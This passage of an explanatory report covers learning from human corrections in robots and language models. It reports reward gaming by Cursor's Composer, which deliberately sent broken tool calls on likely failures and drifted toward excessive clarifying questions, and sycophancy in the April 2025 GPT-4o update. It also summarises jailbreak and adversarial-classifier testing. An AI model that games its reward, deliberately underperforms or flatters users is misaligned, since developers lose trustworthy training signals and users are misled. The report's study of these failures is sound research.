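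Neither study provides much evidence about rare cases. The doctors found growths in roughly a quarter to a third of patients, so they had regular practice, whereas a remote operator might deal with a funeral procession once in a career.

### Automation bias

Even a skilled person may accept a wrong suggestion from a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

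A system that asks for help should therefore be careful about showing its own answer. If a car sends a remote operator the question "Is it safe to go?", the operator may be inclined to say yes. A neutral question such as "What is the person in the road doing?" reveals less of the system's own answer. But it takes the operator more work to answer, which matters when there are 10,000 requests.

### When human help improves results

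Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare experiments that used different scores. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

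The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

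Both tasks left room for improvement. If the people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the bird images and 88% of the reviews.

The results behind these averages vary widely, and the experiments predate today's models. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, which is different from deferral. Only three experiments divided the work in advance between people and AI. Their average gain was 0.22, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

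Whether deferral improves accuracy depends on who is better at the cases the system passes on. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and people are right 90% of the time. Letting people overrule the model in every case could easily reduce accuracy. But if the model is right on only 40% of the 5% of cases it finds hardest, and people are right on 80% of those, passing on just those cases would raise overall accuracy from 95% to 97%.

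*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham et al., 2023) describes a system that learned from past records when to accept an AI's reading of a breast scan and when to use the doctors' decision. On British screening data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the doctors' usual process without missing more cancers. But the doctors had already made their decisions in ordinary practice, and they might perform differently if they received only the difficult scans.

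Human help is most dependable when the person has information that the system lacks. When Ren and colleagues' robot asked which bowl to put in the microwave, the person who gave the instruction knew which one they meant. A remote operator helping a car in an edge case may see only what the car's cameras show, and may never have seen a similar situation either.

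## Robots that learn from human corrections

A person helping a robot arm usually has a better view than a remote operator helping a car, because they can stand next to the arm and see the whole workbench. Robot arms also repeat short tasks, so researchers can correct a robot, retrain it and count how often it then succeeds. These experiments test human help and continual learning together on physical machines.

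### Why good demonstrations leave a robot brittle

Many robots learn by imitation. A person guides the robot through a task by remote control, often dozens of times, and a neural network learns to predict the person's movements from the camera images.

Suppose a robot learns from 50 good demonstrations to stack rings on a peg. It then releases a ring at a slight angle, and the ring catches on the tip of the peg. None of the demonstrations shows a stuck ring, so the robot's next movement is a guess. If it then puts another ring on top, the scene looks even less like the demonstrations, and the next guess will probably be worse. Small errors can compound this way until the task fails.

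Recording more good demonstrations does little to fix this, because skilled people rarely get rings stuck. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found that only 3.7% of the sampled recordings contained a recovery from a mistake.

### DAgger and the cost of compounding errors

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell worked out how much compounding can matter in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Suppose a task has T steps, and each step costs between 0, if it goes well, and 1, if it goes badly. In the situations that an expert reaches, the robot chooses a different action from the expert with probability e. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as:

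e × T²

T is squared because the robot can make a mistake at any of the T steps, and that mistake can spoil all the steps after it. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 bad steps per attempt. This value of T is realistic, since a robot that chose 50 small movements at a time and carried out 30 a second would make 108 choices in a three-minute task.

A robot that could never recover from a mistake would have a 9.5% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. If it made one, the first would come near the middle on average and spoil about 50 steps. The expected number of bad steps is therefore about 4.9, roughly half the limit.

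Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot attempts the task itself, and the expert then labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the robot and repeats the process. The training data now include rings stuck on pegs, because the robot got them stuck. For the best policy that this produces, the extra cost is at most about:

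u × e × T

Here u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can add to an attempt if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with only one bad step, u is 1 and the limit is 0.1 bad steps per attempt, a hundredth of the limit for plain imitation. If recovery takes 20 bad steps, the limit is 2.

This improvement depends on mistakes being reversible and on the expert giving the right answer in every situation the robot reaches. If the robot makes a mistake it can't undo, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is then no better than plain imitation's. The theorem also requires roughly T rounds of training, or more if u is large, and leaves a remainder that shrinks with further rounds.

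The error rate e also covers different situations in the two limits. For plain imitation, it is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, while for DAgger it is the lowest error rate that a network of this type could achieve across all the situations collected in training. The situations collected for DAgger are messier, so e may be higher. If e rose from 0.001 to 0.01, DAgger's limit would be 1 bad step when u is 1, still much better than the limit of 10 for plain imitation.

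Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart. After 15 rounds, their player no longer fell off the track, while a player trained only on examples of good driving kept falling off no matter how many examples they added.

DAgger helps with unfamiliar situations caused by the robot's own errors, but much less with rare situations caused by its surroundings. If a strange object appeared in 1 of every 10,000 attempts and ruined all 100 steps each time, it would add only 0.01 bad steps to the average per attempt. The robot could stay within DAgger's limit without ever handling the object correctly.

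### From labels to takeovers

Labelling a robot arm's actions is awkward because the expert has to specify exact joint movements without holding the controls. In 2019, Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger, in which a person takes control when the robot gets into trouble and the robot trains on what the person does next. The person no longer labels the rest of the attempt, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't directly apply.

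In most recent systems, the developer trains a policy on demonstrations and sets the robot to work. When the robot is close to failing, a person takes over and either finishes the task or hands back control once the danger has passed. The developer adds the data from these takeovers to the earlier data, retrains the policy and deploys it again. In some systems the person has to notice the trouble, while in others a detector alerts them.

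The simplest way for a robot to learn from a human takeover is to treat it as an extra demonstration. Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this but gives the person's movements more weight in training than the robot's own. It gives very little weight to what the robot did just before the takeover, because those movements probably caused the problem. Sirius requires a person to watch the robot the whole time.

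### Corrections inside reinforcement learning

A robot trained by imitation treats each correction as the right answer, so it copies clumsy corrections as closely as good ones. Reinforcement learning can instead be used to evaluate corrections by their results.

In HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a robot practises by trial and error on real equipment. A separate network uses camera images to detect when the task is complete, which triggers a reward. A person takes over when the robot gets stuck, and the robot learns from both these corrections and its own attempts. Because the robot is trained to maximise reward, not just to copy the person, it can become faster than the person. Luo and colleagues reported near-perfect success on a range of precise tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each.

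The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced another method, Recap, in November 2025. It works with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from there. The method then calculates the advantage of each short sequence of movements:

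advantage = reward during the movements + value afterwards − value before

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, so a value of −100 means that the robot is about 100 steps from finishing. If 16 steps take it from there to a situation worth −70, their advantage is −16 − 70 + 100, or 14, which means they saved 14 steps compared with the robot's usual performance. If the robot is still 100 steps from finishing after those 16 steps, the advantage is −16.

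Recap labels movements as better or worse than expected and trains the model on both kinds, with their labels. When the robot is working, the developer prompts the model for movements labeled better. This lets the robot learn from its failed attempts too. However, Recap automatically labels human corrections as better, so it still depends on the person being good at the task. Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled the robot's output on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

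### Teaching a robot to back up and try again

People who take over from a robot tend to continue the task. In a simulated assembly task, Hu and colleagues found that operators spent 3 to 10 times as long in each takeover continuing the task as returning the robot to a familiar position. A robot trained on these takeovers has to learn to finish the task from many awkward positions, which is difficult.

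RaC gives operators two rules. They must return the robot to a position like those in the original demonstrations before completing the current part of the task. They must end the attempt once that part is done, because later parts would otherwise start from situations the robot would not have reached by itself.

Backing up is useful because it gives the robot another try. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of success and the robot can make up to three. Its overall chance of success is 87.5% if it always manages to back up, and 78% if it manages to back up only 80% of the time.

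These figures assume the tries are independent. A robot that fails because a hanger slipped may well succeed the next time, but one that has mistaken the back of a shirt for the front will keep making the same mistake. Backing up is therefore a good remedy for slips but a weaker one for edge cases the robot doesn't understand.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC with 60 trials on each of three real tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeaway box. The robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two teams used different robots and setups, so this comparison is rough. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as training on plain demonstrations to reach the same performance. It also outperformed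 HG-DAgger.

The average success rate can hide attempts that make little progress, so Hu and colleagues also counted how many parts of the task the robot completed in each attempt. With each round of RaC, fewer attempts stalled near the beginning and more reached the later parts. Extra demonstrations did not reduce early stalls as consistently, especially in the simulated assembly task. This is good evidence that RaC makes a robot less brittle within a known task, since the trials started from a wide range of positions.

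Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds backed up more often during successful attempts. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the number of recoveries and the success rate both rose with training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one caused the other. The comparison with HG-DAgger is more convincing because both methods used the same amount of data.

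### Success over successive rounds

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared training on takeovers with training on extra demonstrations across seven tasks for a two-armed robot, including folding a towel and packing a box with a lid. The robot started with 30 demonstrations of each task. In some runs a person decided when to take over and when to hand back control, and in others a program decided by comparing the robot's images and planned movements with past successes. Each round added the takeovers from only five successful attempts per task. They then tested each policy in 25 unassisted trials per task.

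| Training | Average success | Extra time a person controlled the robot, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| 10 more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Takeovers chosen by a person, one round | 45.7% | 78 seconds |
| Takeovers chosen by a person, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Takeovers chosen by the program, one round | 59.4% | 66 seconds |
| Takeovers chosen by the program, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

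The robot learned more from two minutes of takeovers than from almost eight minutes of full demonstrations. Tang and Zhi suggest that the program did better than the person because it handed back control sooner, so the recordings contained less of what the robot could already do. The person's choices still led to slightly better results on two of the seven tasks. The table leaves out the time the person spent watching for trouble, so it understates the work those takeovers took.

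Three rounds with the program raised success from 28% to 88% on one longer task and from 8% to 48% on another, in which the robot has to fold two towels and put them in a bag with a cable.

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared their system with Sirius. When their system detects a failure, the robot retraces its movements to an earlier point while a person puts the objects back. The person then demonstrates what to do from there. This makes it possible to recover from some otherwise irreversible mistakes, such as a mug falling on its side. The method works in a laboratory because a person can restore the scene, which is impossible after a road crash.

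Across four tasks, two rounds of retraining raised ARMADA's success rate by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain with Sirius. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as a more than fourfold increase in the success rate itself. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius, but ARMADA started with a higher share because resetting the scene takes extra human work.

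After the corrections, the robot still often misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply it had gripped a cup. Yu and colleagues concluded that demonstrations of better movements could not completely fix these errors, because the robot was misperceiving the scene.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains of the recent studies. The team trained one policy to do the task and a separate one to repair the scene. If a ring gets stuck, for example, the repair policy receives the instruction "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model checks the cameras every 10 seconds and decides whether the robot should continue, attempt a repair or ask a person for help. One person can supervise four robots this way.

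Liu and colleagues tested each policy on four tasks, with 20 trials per task. The original policy succeeded in 19 of 80 trials (23.8%). After training on takeovers and successful attempts, it succeeded in 62 (77.5%), and with the repair policy also switched on, in 70 (87.5%). The first improvement is far too large to be chance. The second is less certain, since a difference of eight trials would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

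During training on one of the tasks, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in 7 of 8 attempts in the first round and in none of 7 in the fourth. The drop is encouraging, but with so few attempts, the true takeover rate in the fourth round could have been as high as about 35%. In a later 14-minute session on four robots, the task policy completed 22 of 31 attempts, and people were in control for 11% of the robots' total time.

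### When the corrections are poor

All these systems need people who can correct the robot well. Correcting Tang and Zhi's robot is fairly easy because the control arms move along with the robot's arms, so they are already in position when the person takes over. Correcting a humanoid robot is much harder.

*ROVE* (2026) describes experiments by XPENG Robotics and three universities on a humanoid robot. The operator wears a virtual reality headset and controls the robot's body and hands by moving their own. To take over, they first have to match the robot's pose, and they can't feel what it is touching. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back before they began to help.

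When the researchers trained the robot to copy these takeovers, as in HG-DAgger, it did worse on both test tasks than when it was trained only on demonstrations, and it often picked up the operators' hesitation. HG-DAgger had improved the robot in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so whether copying corrections helps seems to depend heavily on how easily people can control the machine.

*ROVE* keeps the takeovers but uses reinforcement learning to separate the useful parts from the fumbling. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with −500. The researchers also add a penalty of −500 at the moment the operator stops fumbling and starts to make progress. The robot's original mistake and the fumbling both lead to this penalty, so they get low values. The recovery comes after the penalty, so its value isn't lowered.

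The method also estimates values optimistically. Suppose operators have recovered from the same near-failure once in 50 steps and once in 150. Averaging the two gives the situation a value of −100. Giving results above the estimate nine times as much weight as results below it raises the value to −60. The slow recovery then looks much worse than expected, so the robot learns to prefer the fast one. The researchers also trained the value network on videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, which include recoveries that robots rarely produce.

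Over three rounds, success at wiping marks off a whiteboard rose from 9 to 16 of 20 trials, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 17 to 26 of 30. The researchers also tested where to put the penalty. Putting it at the start of the takeover, before the fumbling, lowered success on the whiteboard from 65% to 50% with the other settings unchanged. The difference is only three trials, so the case for the exact placement rests more on reasoning than on data.

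The operators fumbled visibly but eventually completed the tasks. In an edge case, a person can give a worse kind of correction by smoothly and confidently carrying out the wrong decision. A method that evaluates corrections by their results could detect this only if the reward reflected the bad result.

### New layouts, scenes and faults

Most of these results come from robots that practised a task, received corrections on it and then attempted the same task again, usually with the objects in different places.

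*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between practice and held-out tests. In its system, Robo-COP, a language model chooses between scripted movements and a trained policy, and keeps notes on what worked. Robo-COP also cuts its own attempts into short segments and trains the policy on the successful ones. It learns from its own experience without human corrections, but the test still helps in judging how far such learning extends.

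Zhang and colleagues gave the system 100 practice trials on each of ten simulated tasks. They then stopped all learning and tested it on 50 new arrangements of the objects in each task. One comparison system kept notes but never changed the policy, and another retrained the policy every 30 trials without checking the result.

| System | Last 25 practice trials | New arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 67.6% | 64.8% |
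| Retraining on a schedule | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Robo-COP | 73.6% | 73.8% |

The success rate hardly dropped on the new arrangements, so the system had learned more than the exact positions it practised on. But the tasks and types of object stayed the same, so the test covered only variations on familiar cases.

Robo-COP's 9-point lead over the notes-only system is also hard to attribute entirely to retraining. On the four tasks where Robo-COP ended up with its original policy, it still led by 5.5 points, although the two systems differed there only in their notes and practice histories. On the six tasks where it adopted a new policy, it led by 11.3 points. Retraining probably helped, but differences between individual runs could account for much of the lead.

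On three real tasks, Robo-COP succeeded with new arrangements 50.0% of the time on average, and the notes-only system 38.3%. The whole difference came from one task, moving a lid to a towel and the pot's contents to a plate. On that task, Robo-COP succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the notes-only system in 7.

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing a new environment. They had three robots fold towels, each robot with different distracting objects around it, and corrected them during three 20-minute sessions. They then tested the policy on the same task in a fourth scene that it had never trained on, with new objects around the robot. Success there rose steadily with each session, and faster than when they trained a single robot in one scene. The three robots also collected more than twice as much human correction, so the improvement could have come from more data, more varied data or both.

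Changing what the robot has to do can have a much larger effect. The simulated benchmark LIBERO-Pro swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction so that the robot must handle a different one. Zhou and colleagues, who built it in 2025, report that models can score over 90% on the original tasks and close to zero on the changed ones. In results that Liu and colleagues collected, the widely used model π0 scored 0% in all six settings, and its successor averaged 12.8%.

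Recova averaged 78.8% in the same settings, with new starting positions for the objects. This shows that a robot can cope with such changes, but human corrections contributed little to the result. In the simulated tests, the robot used repair programs when its policy got stuck, and a language model had written these by practising in simulation.

Tang and Zhi introduced an unexpected fault by moving a box 5 centimetres as the robot reached for its lid. In all ten trials, the program called the operator after the failed grasp and later returned control at the right time. This is good evidence that the system can hand control to a person when the scene is disturbed, but it doesn't show that earlier corrections helped the robot handle the disturbance itself.

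Recova would suit a test on new faults, because Liu and colleagues developed 25 named repair skills for its four real tasks. They could train the repair policy on corrections for 20 of the faults these skills address and test it on the other five. Currently, the system calls a person when it encounters a fault it has no trained repair for. The person demonstrates the repair, and the robot can use it after the next round of training.

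### Old skills and rejected updates

These systems use replay to limit forgetting. Tang and Zhi, for example, drew two-thirds of each round's training examples from the data they already had.

However, the experiments provide little evidence on how well this protects a robot that does many jobs. Recova, AutoIntervene, ARMADA and RaC all trained a separate policy for each task, so they could not test whether learning to free a stuck ring makes a robot worse at packing a pencil box. A household robot would need one policy, or a few, for hundreds of jobs, so an update that improved one job could make it worse at others.

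Zhang and colleagues checked for regressions within each task. Robo-COP tries out a new policy during normal work and keeps the old one available in case the new one fails. It adopts the new policy only if overall success holds up, the targeted skills have improved, and the skills from earlier updates have not become noticeably worse. In simulation, it rejected 5 of the 12 new policies. In one of the real tasks, it skipped retraining. When the researchers retrained it anyway and used the new policy without a check, success on new arrangements was 20%, compared with 40% for the original policy.

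The checks did not prevent every loss. On the three simulated tasks that the original policy could handle without help, Robo-COP, which had adopted new policies for two of them, succeeded in 80.0% of the held-out trials, while the notes-only system succeeded in 89.3%. Some of the gap may again be variation between runs, but it fits the concern that retraining offers little benefit, and some risk, on tasks a robot already does well.

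## Language models that learn from users and adversarial testers

In these experiments, each human supervisor watched a few robots and stepped in when something went wrong. Chatbots and coding assistants have millions of users, too many to supervise this way, so developers get feedback from two other groups. Adversarial testers search for inputs that make a model fail, while ordinary users rate, accept or reject the model's outputs. Testers can find a rare failure before any user encounters it, though that failure may never occur in ordinary use. Users encounter the rare cases that do occur, but few of them report a bad answer, and some don't notice it.

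### Paying people to fool the model

A tester types an input, reads the model's answer and keeps changing the input until the answer is wrong. Other people then check that the input has a clear right answer, since a question that also confuses humans teaches the model little. The developer adds the checked examples to the training data and retrains the model, and the testers attack the new version. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a public platform for this cycle, starting with four language tasks. At the time, models were quickly reaching very high scores on fixed benchmarks but still failing simple challenge examples.

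Researchers hoped that each round of testing would force testers to find new kinds of failure, until few remained. Whether this makes a model less brittle depends on how well it handles inputs that nobody wrote to fool it.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with a randomised experiment. Crowdworkers read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions about it. Some earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a language model, either BERT or ELECTRA, while others had no model to fool. The researchers assigned workers to these groups at random and gave every group the same articles, so differences between the questions must come from the attempt to fool a model.

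The table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each type.

| Training questions | Written to fool RoBERTa | Biomedical articles | News articles | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 34.1% |
| Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.5% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 24.4% |

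Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, but for questions about biomedical and news articles it worked less well than training on ordinary questions. DROP looks like an exception, but its questions were also collected adversarially. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside test sets after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones.

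The testers may have skewed the data by returning to weaknesses that were easy to exploit. In samples of 100 questions each, 18 of those that workers wrote to fool BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. A model trained on such data sees more numerical questions and fewer of other kinds.

Training only on successful attacks made this worse. Models trained on the random sample, which included questions that BERT had answered correctly, did about as well against adversarial questions and better everywhere else. When Kaushik and colleagues mixed that sample with 23,100 older training questions, RoBERTa did slightly better on biomedical articles than when trained on the ordinary questions (45.7% against 43.1%), though still worse on news. A developer who retrains a model on a log of its failures should probably include successes from the same source.

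### Twenty rounds of attacks

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, which may be too few for the testers to cover many kinds of failure. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), using only ten paragraphs of text to make this affordable. Workers wrote statements about each paragraph, and the model had to decide whether each statement followed from the paragraph. One group attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without a model.

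The ordinary statements produced the best model for the first four rounds, but then stopped helping much, while the adversarial ones continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing version scored 84.4% on an expert-written test about the same paragraphs. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the second model scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but doubling the number of ordinary ones would probably not have closed the gap, because adding more had nearly stopped improving the model.

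Most of the improvement came from having any examples about these paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on each group's data, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary statements and to 85.8% with those from the changing model. On two test sets about other texts, every model scored about the same as the original, which had seen none of the new statements.

The expert test contained new statements about familiar paragraphs, so it was close to a test of repeat cases. The outside test sets were closer to new cases, and 20 rounds of attacks produced no measurable improvement on them. The attacks covered only ten paragraphs, though, and a collection drawn from thousands of texts might generalize better.

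### Redwood's attempt at high reliability

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to build a system that would practically never make one particular kind of mistake. The researchers chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe: a language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt.

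Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, then attacked it in three stages. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and finally contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each stage, they retrained the classifier with the new examples.

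Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Training on the earlier types of attack also made tool-assisted attacks slower, so some protection carried over from one type to another. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers, which suggests that retraining left old weaknesses in place but created few new ones.

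Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. But the test was too small to detect even a large change. With so few misses, the true miss rate for either classifier could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

Much of the low failure rate came from a strict threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation it rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it also blocked around a quarter of the harmless ones. This matters little for a language model, which can write another sentence, but a driverless car can't discard a quarter of its safe manoeuvres and try again.

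Obvious failures can remain even when failures take longer to find. One of Redwood's researchers later spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The team also came to suspect that the classifier had achieved much of its measured gain by learning to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, it had learned to catch repeats of the attackers' tricks more than to recognise injuries in general.

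### Attackers who adapt

Developers now use adversarial testing mostly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The increase is far larger than Redwood's doubling, but the institute still found jailbreaks in every system it tested.

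Models can also write much of the adversarial data. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers generated training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and used people mainly to test the result. In a public demonstration that opened in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. This improves on Redwood's project, but Anthropic had narrowed the task to a few dangerous subjects that it could describe in advance.

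*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to read such results cautiously. The researchers designed new attacks against each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Against most of the defences, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, so they measured something close to repeat cases. The picture from 2021 therefore still seems broadly right: adversarial training reliably protects against attacks like those in the training data, but protection against other attacks needs a separate test.

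### Turning a keystroke into a reward

Ordinary users supply far more feedback than testers, usually without trying to. Cursor Tab, the system that suggests a programmer's next edit, learns from whether people press the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

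0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. The expected reward is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%, so in the second case the model does better to suggest nothing. A separate detector of bad suggestions is unnecessary because the model learns from the rewards when not to make one. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

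To learn from these rewards, the system uses a method called policy gradient. If s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, and R is the reward, the direction in which to change the weights is:

average over requests of [R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave its action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation works only with data from the current model, which is why Cursor releases new versions so quickly.

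### Why common cases dominate

Because this is an average over requests, each kind of request counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose an update raises the expected reward by 0.001 on ordinary requests but lowers it by 0.5 on a kind that makes up 1 request in 1,000. The ordinary requests raise the average by about 0.001 and the rare ones lower it by 0.0005, so training favours the update. At 400 million requests a day, about 400,000 would get much worse responses.

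Explicit ratings are even less common. If 1% of users rate an answer and a rare situation comes up 50 times, there is a 60% chance that the developer receives no rating of it.

Acceptance also measures the user's judgment at the time. A programmer may accept code that works on every normal date but fails on 29 February, and the model still receives a reward of 0.75. Cursor Tab's higher acceptance rate therefore does not show how the accepted code behaved in unusual conditions.

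Cursor's later system, Composer, edits code on request and learns from feedback that extends slightly further than the earlier system's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs regression tests before releasing the new version. In live comparisons in 2026, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the system responded 10.3% faster.

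Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because by then the user has had time to run the code. But the improvements are small, and the company gave no margins of error. The figures are also averages, like Cursor Tab's, and don't separate out rare cases.

### Composer avoids difficult tasks

Composer also learned to game its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to send a correctly formatted instruction, called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no negative reward for them. It learned to deliberately send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

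Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call earns 0. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, trying has an expected reward of 0.8, so a deliberately broken call offers no advantage. This form of reward gaming therefore concentrates in edge cases, and it also removes them from the data that could have taught the model to handle them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

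In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right in an unfamiliar situation, but a quirk in the reward kept favoring more questions, and the share of requests Composer answered with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. A developer who trains a model to defer to humans could easily run into the same problem, because a rising number of questions can look like growing caution.

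Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because users trying to get work done will object, so each attempt works like a bug report. Cursor has also seen reward gaming in the artificial tasks it uses to train a later version of Composer, so live feedback is not the only source of the problem. The argument relies on users noticing and objecting, but Cursor's own monitoring caught the fall in editing, and users may even rate flattery more highly.

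### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

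In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

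A new signal doesn't have to be large to have this effect. Suppose flattery raises a response's user rating by 0.3 and lowers its score on the main signal by 0.1. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by:

0.3w − 0.1(1 − w)

This is positive when w is above 25%. Training therefore discourages flattery at 20% but encourages it at 30%, even though the main signal still has more than twice the weight.

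OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Standard tests of its behaviour looked good, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results from users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If people rate flattery highly, it will look like an improvement in such a trial, however many people take part.

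Adversarial testing could have complemented ordinary user feedback here, since a few people paid to look for excessive agreement would probably have found it in an afternoon. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when user trials look good.

### Pleasing and misleading the raters

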